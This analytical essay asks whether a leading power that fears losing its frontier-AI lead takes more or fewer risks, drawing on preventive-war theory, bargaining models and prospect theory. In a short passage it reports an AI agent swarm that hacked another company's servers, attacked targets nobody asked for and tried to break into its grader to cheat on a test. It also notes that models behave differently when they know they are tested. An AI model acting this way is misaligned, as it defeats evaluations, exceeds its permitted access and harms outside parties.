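# Does Fear of Losing Its AI Lead Make a Leading Power Take More or Fewer Risks?

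## What the question asks and how it could be answered

The United States makes the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI, and China is its closest competitor. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American worry about losing that position to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. How this worry affects American behaviour is one case of the older question of how states, people and firms act when they expect to lose ground. Scholars of international relations, psychologists and economists have long studied that question, and they do not agree.

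On one view, a leading power that fears losing its lead will take more risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes up a Cold War comparison made by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang. People who said "better dead than Red" thought defeat worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who think the same way about losing an AI race might accept a chance of ten per cent or more that an AI system escapes human control.

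On another view, fear of losing its lead makes a state more careful or more willing to bargain. The leading state has much to lose from a disaster it causes, and a deal made while it is still ahead may preserve an advantage it would gradually lose by waiting. Similar reasoning underlies *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic. He wants companies and then governments to slow development together, and expects this to allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

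In September 2026, Americans argued for and against an AI slowdown within days of each other. *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (The News International, 2026) reports that President Trump, asked whether he would support a slowdown, pointed to China and said "Whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who trace Johnson's refusal and Amodei's appeal for a slowdown to the same anxiety about China catching up. Those experts have an obvious interest in that reading, but if they are even partly right, we cannot predict what a leading power will do just from knowing that it is afraid.

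### The terms

A leading power is the state with the strongest position in a technology or in the international system. In frontier AI in 2026, that is the United States. But private companies build the systems rather than its government, and they fear each other as well as China. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" on safety, so a company may rush a release more because of an American competitor than a Chinese one.

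Perceived decline is the belief among a state's leaders that its lead is shrinking or will shrink, whether or not they are right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed about as well as some of the best from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief lobbyist then wrote to the White House that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing" and asked it to slash regulation, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. His letter expresses perceived decline, but he had a reason to spread that belief. Presidents have a reason to play it down. When a slowdown came up in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, in remarks quoted by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Public statements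 are therefore a poor guide to how worried the speakers are.

A safety margin is the testing, delay, safeguards and spare capacity kept between what a system can do and what its makers know how to do safely. Suppose a company's testers need eight weeks to find out whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon, but the company releases it after three because a Chinese model is about to appear. The company has cut its safety margin by five weeks. It would also cut the margin if its testers caught a model deceiving them and it kept training the model, even though its own rules called for a pause until they knew why. Margins can also grow. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with badges and company laptops.

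Development risk is the danger a state creates by building or deploying its own technology too fast. Shortening tests or skipping a pause creates this risk, and a government adds to it by urging such haste or declining to forbid it. A state can also take risks against a rival, such as sabotage, a blockade or an attack on a data centre. A government may take many risks of one kind and few of the other, so a single scale of "risk-taking" would not capture its behaviour. It could, for example, require long tests at home while doing all it can to cripple the rival's industry.

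### What a safety margin protects against

In 2022, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code. By June 2026, when Amodei wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*, they were writing more than half of the code at the big AI companies. The companies now use their models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and fears that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

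That July, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked, on its own, into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a test. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). In Amodei's account of the hack, a swarm of AI agents took part, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet.

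The underlying difficulty is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Testing helps only so far because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A quick test is especially likely to pass a model that will misbehave in use. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and says the company has no plan yet for aligning systems far more intelligent than people. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, replies that such figures are subjective estimates and that the people who offer them also have financial and political interests. Both points seem fair, but a safety margin makes sense even at much lower odds than Hubinger's.

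Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI policy until August 2025, told TIME that most people there thought the idea of runaway self-improvement was overblown. An official who sees no danger in a shorter test is not knowingly taking a risk by allowing one. The public may face the same danger whether or not the official sees it, but fear of China would not fully explain the decision.

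### Four responses open to a worried leader

A leading power that sees its lead shrinking can speed up by taking fewer safety precautions, hold its rival back, bargain for mutual limits, or accept a smaller lead. It will usually mix these options.

Speeding up with less safety is the only one of the four that is directly reckless with frontier AI, because it is the only one in which the state reduces the safety margin around its own systems. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the reasoning for it in early 2025. He said that if Americans "hobble" themselves with unnecessary regulations, China will take advantage and win. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, rejected that reasoning, telling TIME that there is little point in winning a race to a technology that works against you. A government can also help its companies go faster without reducing safety,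 by getting power stations and data centres built and leaving every test in place.

People also disagree about how much speed a state gains by dropping safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that is right, a frightened leader would gain almost nothing by cutting safety. However, the estimate leaves out a full pause, which most advocates want only if China pauses too.

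In practice, holding the rival back mostly means export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or computing access abroad. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that America's task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage" by making it easier for China to catch up. Such a policy can reduce danger by lengthening the lead, which gives the leader more time to be cautious. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if the leader wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

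The same policy can also increase danger. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if it comes to believe the United States is. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A lead that Washington regards as a safety margin could therefore give Beijing a reason to act soon. In a war game that TIME watched in Paris, the team playing the United States cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that the odds of an invasion of Taiwan had gone up, though the moderator's judgement is not evidence of what Beijing would do.

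Bargaining for mutual limits would protect the margin on both sides if the limits held. Rendall and colleagues think much depends on whether each government could check the other's compliance and whether either would accept the monitoring. Amodei hopes to slow down without giving up the American lead, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib thinks Washington must use the threat of throttling China as leverage to get an agreement that binds both countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei likewise recommends combining talks with China and firm export controls.

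Accepting a smaller lead means keeping the tests and pauses even as the rival gets closer. According to Bauschard, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, since slowing by more would put Chinese projects in front. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June 2026. Amodei would like an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. On those figures, the United States could gain at most nine months by acting alone and would need China's agreement for the rest.

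### Far ahead, slipping, and behind

A state that is far ahead in AI can pause for a year and still be first, while a state that is behind may gamble because it would lose anyway if it were careful. The United States, by most accounts, is between the two because it is ahead but losing ground. It can still use its lead, but the lead may be gone if it waits.

A leading power that fears losing its lead could become either less cautious or more cautious. Under Amodei's limit, a nine-month lead permits nine months of extra caution and a three-month lead permits only three, which suggests that safety margins will shrink as the rival approaches. But the leader could also decide to use its remaining lead for safety now, or trade it for a deal, because it will have no lead left later. Answering the question requires evidence about which of these a real government is more likely to do.

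Much of that evidence concerns competitors that were behind. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand", a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear missiles, and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. This does not show that a leading state would do the same. Theories of preventive war cover leading states in decline, but the danger they describe is an attack on the rival, not an accident at home.

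It can also be unclear which position a country is in. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best models while the other has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A government may feel safe or beaten depending on which of these it watches.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has a serious weakness.

- Theories of power shifts explain why a declining leader might attack a rival, but say little about how carefully it handles its own inventions.
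- Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, rests mainly on individuals choosing between gambles with known odds, whereas a government is many people facing odds that nobody knows.
- Research on threatened organisations studies real institutions, mostly firms, whose worst outcome is bankruptcy.
- Formal models of technology races give exact answers, but from assumptions about the cost of losing and the price of caution that nobody has measured.
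- Experiments and war games can put a player in the lead and then shrink it, but the players risk points or small sums of money, and in war games the designers' beliefs shape the result.
- Comparisons of declining great powers use the decisions of actual governments, but the cases are few and the decline was in general economic or military strength.
- Histories of earlier dangerous technologies show people deciding about safety under pressure, but historians write most about the races that ended in disaster.
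- American conduct towards China is the only direct evidence on the case at hand, but the record is short, and commercial interest and domestic politics often push the same way as fear.

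## What theories of power shifts and preventive war predict

Most scholars of power shifts think it is dangerous when one great power catches up with another, but they disagree about which side takes the risks. American fear of losing the AI lead may explain a great deal of the danger if the leader takes them, but it explains little if the power that is catching up does.

### The rising challenger or the declining leader

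A power transition occurs when a challenger approaches or overtakes the dominant state in power. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski built a theory of war around such transitions in the 1950s, and he and Kugler developed it further in *The War Ledger* (1980). In this theory, the dominant state shapes trade, alliances and institutions to suit itself, and most other states go along because they also benefit. Countries that grow powerful later find the benefits already shared out. P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* quotes Organski's observation that the powerful and dissatisfied nations are usually these latecomers.

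Organski and Kugler argue that war is most likely when a rising country catches up with the leader and still dislikes the international order. The challenger takes the risk, since the leader has little reason to overturn an order it built. They mention that one nation's gains can frighten others into a war to reverse them, but their theory rests mainly on the challenger's grievance. Applied to AI, it suggests that Chinese leaders' resentment of the American-led order matters more than American anxiety about losing the lead.

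In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) starts from Thucydides, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. He argues that an international order reflects the balance of power when it was made. States then grow at different rates until their privileges no longer match their power, and a hegemonic war, fought over who leads the system, resolves the mismatch. The challenger may start the war to gain privileges that match its new strength, or the leader may start it before losing its advantage.

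Jack Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that the motive for preventive war arises when leaders believe their state's military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's, and fear the consequences. The motive is stronger when they expect to decline faster and end up further behind, think a later war is more probable, and see a better chance of winning now with acceptable losses. Only relative decline matters, so a growing state can still have the motive if its rival is growing faster. Officials in Washington could therefore believe the United States was losing ground to a rival even while American AI companies released better models every few months.

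Levy disagreed with Organski. He thought a narrowing gap affects the stronger state more than a rapid rise affects the challenger. But he thought a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing rival has less reason to attack, because nothing yet threatens its position. Weak states rarely attack for preventive reasons either, because they would probably lose. The motive should therefore be strongest in a leader whose advantage is still usable but shrinking, which is roughly the position of the United States in AI.

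Dale Copeland's dynamic differentials theory, published in 2000, also places the danger with the declining leader. "Differentials" are gaps in power between states, and they are "dynamic" because what matters is how a state's leaders expect those gaps to change. In a later essay, *Preventive War*, Levy describes the theory as more integrated than most writing on the subject, which he treats as a loose collection of hypotheses. He draws from it the claim that decline is more dangerous when two powers are much stronger than the rest. With several great powers, a declining state can hope to find allies against its rival later, and a damaging war now might leave it exposed to a third power. With only two, it has fewer potential allies and less to fear from other states. Frontier AI has two serious national contenders, so on Copeland's reasoning it is the more dangerous kind of rivalry.

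Scholars can count the same war for either side of the dispute, so history does not easily settle it. Copeland reads Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as preventive, because Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline once trade restrictions cut them off from needed resources. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, list Japan, along with Germany, among the weak and rising states that went to war. Both descriptions are defensible, since Japan had risen for decades and then faced a much larger economy that was arming quickly.

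Two rivals can both believe they are declining at the same time. Levy suggests that in 1941 Japan feared losing its regional superiority, while the United States may have feared for its global position. The same could happen with AI if American leaders saw their lead in the best models shrinking while Chinese leaders saw their country falling further behind in computing power.

### Why a deal can fail

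In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments fight at all, a question earlier writers had mostly passed over. War is costly, so both sides should prefer some settlement to fighting. This holds even when one state expects to decline, because its rising rival does not want to be attacked while still weak and has good reason to offer concessions. Fearon asks what might prevent the rising state from making concessions that would avert an attack.

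His answer is the commitment problem: a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a deal made today may not hold. A model with two periods shows when this leads to war. Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute something worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war keeps it for both. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with the lower probability p2. Fighting costs it c, and d is the weight it puts on the later period. If it fights now, it can expect

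p1(1 + d) − c.

If it waits, the most the rising state can hand over today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the later period the rising state will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(p2 − c).

The declining state fights if

p1(1 + d) − c > 1 + d(p2 − c).

The table gives three cases, all with p1 = 0.8 and d = 0.9.

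| Case | Later chance of winning (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.27 | Fight |
| Mild decline | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.54 | Wait |
| Steep decline, costly war | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.00 | Wait |

In the case of steep decline, both states could do better than war. If the declining state received 0.8 of the prize in each period, its total payoff would be 1.52, compared with 1.42 from war. The rising state would get 0.38, compared with 0.28 from war if fighting also reduced its payoff by 0.1. But in the later period, the rising state could cut the declining state's share from 0.8 to 0.3, and nobody could stop it. The declining state attacks because it foresees this.

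In the last row, the declining state would lose so much by fighting that it could not credibly threaten war later either. It would therefore get nothing in the second period, but it still prefers to take everything now and wait.

Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods and reaches the same result. The declining state attacks if the power shift is too large relative to its costs of war. Its leaders fear the peace they will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if the rival has no plan ever to attack. In 1914, the growth of the Russian army alarmed German leaders. Even without invading, Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary felt threatened. Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint, because Russia would have been tempted to press its advantage whatever its leaders had first intended.

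Fearon doubts that this reasoning alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But he thinks it made them much more willing to risk a war. Levy knows of no war that a preventive motive would have been enough to cause by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several apparently different routes to war. In each, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because a rising state can satisfy its rival during a gradual shift with a long series of small concessions. If both states care a great deal about the future and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, the declining state attacks only when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than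 25 percentage points. Powell adds that, even without a sudden shift, a state may attack because deterring its rival year after year would use more resources than trying to remove the threat once.

The models also imply ways to make a deal hold. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, for example, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be a limit on chips or data centres, which inspectors could count, rather than a promise about how a government will use its systems in ten years.

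### Why a motive for attack is not a motive for haste

Fearon and Powell model the decision whether to go to war, and their models don't include laboratories, tests or accidents. A leading power that followed their logic exactly might therefore bomb its rival's data centres while keeping every safety rule at home.

Levy uses the term preventive war only for forceful responses to military threats, and notes that a declining state can also turn to covert action, arms, allies, other forms of containment or economic revival. In 1987 he guessed that great powers would hesitate to rely on allies for their long-term security, and that some might prefer industrial revival to force if the immediate military threat was not too great. Building better AI faster belongs with arming and industrial revival. Levy set these alternatives aside to study the motive for war on its own, so his account does not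 predict how carefully a frightened government would pursue them.

The prediction that fear of decline leads to thinner safety margins depends on two further assumptions. The first is that moving faster restores the lead. If the rival copied each advance within weeks, or sped up in response, the leader would take on more danger and end up in the same position. The second is that safety work slows development. If testers can work while engineers prepare the next model, or if electricity is the main bottleneck, cutting tests saves little time.

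Extending the two-period model shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose war is ruled out and the leader expects p2 to be 0.4 if it keeps its safety margin and 0.7 if it drops it, but dropping it risks an accident that would leave the leader with nothing in either period. With c still at 0.1, keeping the margin is worth 1.27, and dropping it is worth 1.54 if no accident happens. The leader would then accept an accident risk of up to about 17 per cent. A less worried leader, who expects a p2 of 0.6 with the margin and still 0.7 without it, would accept only about 6 per cent, so fear of decline does increase development risk in this version of the model.

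But if dropping the margin raised p2 only from 0.4 to 0.42, even the more frightened leader would accept a risk of no more than about 1.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a real AI accident could do far more harm than winning the race would do good. Still, the example shows that fear makes haste worthwhile only to the extent that haste improves the leader's position, and Astral Codex Ten's estimate implies that it would hardly do so.

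Domestic politics may also affect the two kinds of risk differently, making a democracy less willing to attack a rival but more willing to cut its own safety margin. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy considers this too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. One reason is that an elected leader faces the political consequences of a war at once but can leave the consequences of delay to a successor. The same short horizon could lead to more risk-taking on safety. A president who insists on long tests may be blamed this year for a delayed model, while the accident those tests would have prevented might happen under someone else.

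In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues more directly that fierce rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible among companies. His argument concerns competition in general and would apply equally to a leader pulling away, a leader losing ground and a laggard, so it does not establish whether a shrinking lead makes the problem worse.

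### Preventive attack over AI

Power-transition theory holds that national power comes from population, economic capacity and political capacity. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI affects these sources, and should therefore be studied as a change in how states generate power rather than as one more military capability. If so, a Chinese company could overtake OpenAI on every test of model quality without causing a power transition. China would also have to use its models to build greater wealth and state capacity than the United States had, which would probably take longer. American leaders might still panic if they lost first place in model quality, although the theory would give them no reason to.

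Levy's hypotheses suggest why AI nonetheless worries people who study preventive war. He expects a declining state to be more willing to attack if the coming shift in power is large, fast and permanent, or if its rival is about to cross a threshold. The clearest such threshold so far has been building nuclear weapons, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to stop its enemies from building them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, might be another such threshold and also bring a large, fast and permanent shift in power.

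However, Levy notes that a strike may not be worth the risk if the victim can rebuild within a few years. Destroying a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States, so data centres are already targets in war. Bombing them on a nuclear power's territory in peacetime would be a far more serious decision.

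*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) presents a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI, drawing on three scenarios of how the pressure to attack could turn into war. Burdette and Demelash, who wrote it at the American research institute RAND, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

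Their finding, like Copeland's theory, points to the leader as the likely attacker, because the leader is the state trying to preserve a monopoly. It also fits Levy's observation that weak states seldom attack stronger ones for preventive reasons. However, the finding concerns a leader that already has AGI and sees a rival about to get it. The United States in late 2026 is in a weaker position, with a lead of some months in models that other companies and countries are also building, so an attack would protect less.

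Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the same research that convincing policymakers of AI's potential power may make them more willing to consider an attack. This is awkward because it seems obvious that experts should tell policymakers how powerful AI may become.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying the computers. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope it would deter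 every country from an outright bid for AI dominance.

A leading power that accepted this doctrine could take the risk of sabotaging a rival to stop it from catching up. But it would also have to expect sabotage if it raced too openly itself, so it might slow its own development.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. They raised three objections, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. First, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Second, neither could count on intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, because AI progress has no obvious line at which an attack becomes necessary. Third, a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent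 it. These objections seem strong against large physical strikes but are weaker against quiet sabotage of a single training run, which requires no war plan and which the attacker could deny.

The danger of attack also gives a leader a reason not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the main assumption behind calls for the United States to race for superintelligence, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China knows it, China should see an American project as a threat to its survival and may risk a limited war to stop it. The United States could avoid that danger only if China did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China thought it could win. Secrecy is unlikely at the necessary scale, and if China thinks it can win, the race is close and the United States might lose.

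Katzke and Futerman make a parallel argument about development risk. They argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, so anyone who expects the system to bring enormous power should also expect an accident to be disastrous. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to race. Inspection could then solve much of the problem. But the argument would not persuade officials who expect superintelligence to be decisive and easy to control, because they would accept the case for racing and reject the warning about accidents.

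Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, is less hopeful about agreements, because superintelligence may make the commitment problem worse than anything Fearon described. A country that breaks a treaty can ordinarily lose trade and allies, but other countries couldn't punish one with a decisive advantage this way, so they couldn't rely on its earlier promises. Delaney puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at more than 50 per cent. Possible remedies include better lie detection for leaders, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country subjugate others.

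In the two-period model, only the rising state has trouble making a believable promise, but in AI both sides do. Washington might fear that China would break a deal after catching up, and Beijing might fear that the United States would break it after pulling further ahead. A leading power that wanted to trade its advantage for mutual limits would therefore have to make its own restraint believable as well as verify its rival's.

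### How decisive AGI would be

All these arguments for attack depend on a large shift in power, and it is far from certain that AGI would bring one. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself argues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability created by nuclear weapons. An attacker would need to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once, with a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with an enormous economic lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

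Under Powell's condition, no shift in power makes attack worthwhile if war would destroy half or more of what the two sides are fighting over. Nuclear war could destroy that much, so even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would not justify starting one. Small attacks are harder to rule out, because a government that believes it can sabotage a laboratory without starting a war may expect to lose little by doing so, and the commitment problem then returns. Nuclear deterrence also does not remove the fear of a worse peace. A China with better AI might set the terms of trade and technical standards without ever threatening to invade anyone.

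Mazarr offers another reason for doubt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields and probably more slowly than some advocates suggest. Scientific discoveries would still need checking, and factories would still have to make the new weapons. In Powell's account, a gradual shift like this leaves room for bargaining. Amodei says AI progress has since sped up sharply, which makes a slow transition harder to assume, but military power may not shift as fast as models improve.

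Readers of Delaney's essay raised similar doubts. One had come to think that a single country with superintelligence would have less than a 10 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Another expected other governments to see superintelligence mostly as a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread too gradually to alarm them.

Leaders' beliefs about the size of an AI advantage may matter more than its actual size. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. They recommend making American AI resilient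 enough to survive an attack. A country that could withstand an attack and keep operating would have less to fear from its rival's progress.

Fear of China gives American officials a motive both to attack and to hurry if they share that expectation, but much less reason to do either if they think it is overblown.

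## What prospect theory and research on threatened organisations predict

Fearon and Powell assume that leaders care only about how much they end up with. Psychologists have found that people also care how that compares with what they had or expected. A nine-month lead in AI might please officials who had expected China to catch up, and alarm officials who had previously held a two-year lead. If leaders also judge outcomes this way, fear of losing a lead could change how much risk they accept even when the stakes stay the same.

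Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the main account of why people gamble when they face losses. It predicts gambling mainly when a moderate loss looks certain or nearly so, and a small chance of catastrophe can make it predict caution instead. People often leave out these conditions and say that losing makes people gamble, which would mean that a leading power in decline will gamble too. Research on organisations suggests that they can also react to threat by doing more of what they already know how to do.

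### How people weigh losses

In prospect theory, people judge whether an outcome is a gain or a loss by comparing it with a reference point. This is usually what they have now, but it can also be what they expected or think they deserve.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how people value outcomes on either side of this point. They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if winning paid about $200. This is called loss aversion, because a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The students also showed diminishing sensitivity, meaning each further dollar lost mattered a little less than the one before.

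People also misjudge probabilities, giving small ones too much weight and large ones too little. The typical student treated a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as being as bad as losing $8 for certain, although the average loss is only $5. A 95 per cent chance of losing $100 seemed only as bad as losing $84 for certain.

Tversky and Kahneman summarised the choices in two equations. The value of a gain or loss x is

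v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The 2.25 represents loss aversion, and the exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity. For losses, a probability p receives the weight

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

Suppose someone must choose between losing 50 for certain and tossing a coin to lose either 100 or nothing. The sure loss scores −70. Losing 100 scores −129, but an even chance has a weight of only 0.454, so the gamble scores −59. The typical person would therefore gamble, although both options lose 50 on average.

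The gamble scores better because losing 100 feels less than twice as bad as losing 50, and because people underweight the even chance. Loss aversion doesn't affect that result, since it multiplies both scores by 2.25. By itself, loss aversion makes people more cautious, because it puts them off bets that could leave them either better or worse off than they are now.

Now add a small chance of catastrophe. The sure loss is 68, and the gamble offers a 50 per cent chance of losing nothing, a 48 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The average loss is again the same for both. In the 1992 version of the theory, the worst outcome receives the weight w(0.02), which is 0.062, or about three times its true probability. The loss of 100 receives w(0.50) − w(0.02), which is 0.392. The gamble therefore scores

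0.062 × (−982) + 0.392 × (−129) = −112,

against −92 for the sure loss, so the typical person takes the sure loss.

The result depends on how the person treats the 2 per cent, as the table shows.

| Sure loss | Gamble (otherwise lose nothing) | Treatment of the odds | Score of sure loss | Score of gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% lose 100 | Weighted as in 1992 | −70 | −59 | Gamble |
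| 68 | 48% lose 100, 2% lose 1,000 | Weighted as in 1992 | −92 | −112 | Sure loss |
| 68 | 48% lose 100, 2% lose 1,000 | Taken at face value | −92 | −82 | Gamble |
| 68 | 48% lose 100, 2% lose 1,000 | The 2% ignored | −92 | −57 | Gamble |
| 95 | 45% lose 100, 5% lose 1,000 | Weighted as in 1992 | −124 | −154 | Sure loss |

The last row is a check. Tversky and Kahneman thought their weighting equation worked well only for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, so it is less reliable at 2 per cent. They also warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

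In AI, continuing tests while the rival closes part of the gap resembles the sure loss. Skipping the tests resembles the gamble, since it may or may not preserve the lead and adds a small chance of disaster. An official who worries about that small chance should keep the tests. But according to Ball, most Trump officials thought the idea of runaway self-improvement was overblown. They would be closer to the row in which the person ignores the 2 per cent, so prospect theory predicts that they would gamble.

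Diminishing sensitivity adds to the danger. In prospect theory, a loss of 1,000 feels only 7.6 times as bad as a loss of 100. If officials similarly underestimate how much worse the end of civilisation would be than a costly accident, they will take too little care to prevent it.

### Which lead counts as normal

The reference point can change the decision even without a catastrophe. Suppose a nine-month American lead will shrink to six months if the government insists on full tests. Waiving them is a gamble, with an even chance that the lead stays at nine months or shrinks to three. For officials who regard nine months as normal, the 1992 estimates give the tests a value of −5.9 and the gamble −4.9, so they waive the tests. Officials who would have settled for parity see both options as gains, worth 4.8 for the tests and 4.4 for the gamble, so they keep the tests. Officials who have already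 accepted a six-month lead also keep them, because the gamble could gain or lose them three months and loss aversion makes it unattractive.

Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1979 that people who have not made peace with their losses may accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. A leading power may therefore take the most risks just after its lead shrinks, and fewer as its officials get used to the smaller lead. If the lead keeps shrinking, however, they may never get used to it.

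The theory makes no fixed prediction for the country that is behind. Chinese officials who compared this year's gap with a larger one last year would see a gain and would probably be careful, but if they compared their country's position with that of the United States, they would see a loss and might take more risks.

### Tests on citizens and politicians

The students in the 1992 experiment each received $25 regardless of what they chose, so they had no money at stake in the gambles. But much larger studies have since tested the theory. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the problems from the 1979 article to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original samples ranged from 64 to 141 people. Twelve of the theory's 13 predicted contrasts between problems appeared again, though 77 per cent of the effects on individual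 problems were smaller than in 1979.

The weakest finding was the reflection effect, the switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses. It appeared in 73 per cent of the tests across countries, while the other effects appeared in every country. In the one contrast that failed overall, people split almost evenly over both gains and losses, so there was no preference to reverse. Oliver (2018) notes that researchers have seldom tested the full pattern and have had mixed results with money. This is a problem for the claim that declining powers gamble, which depends on the reflection effect more than on any other part of the theory.

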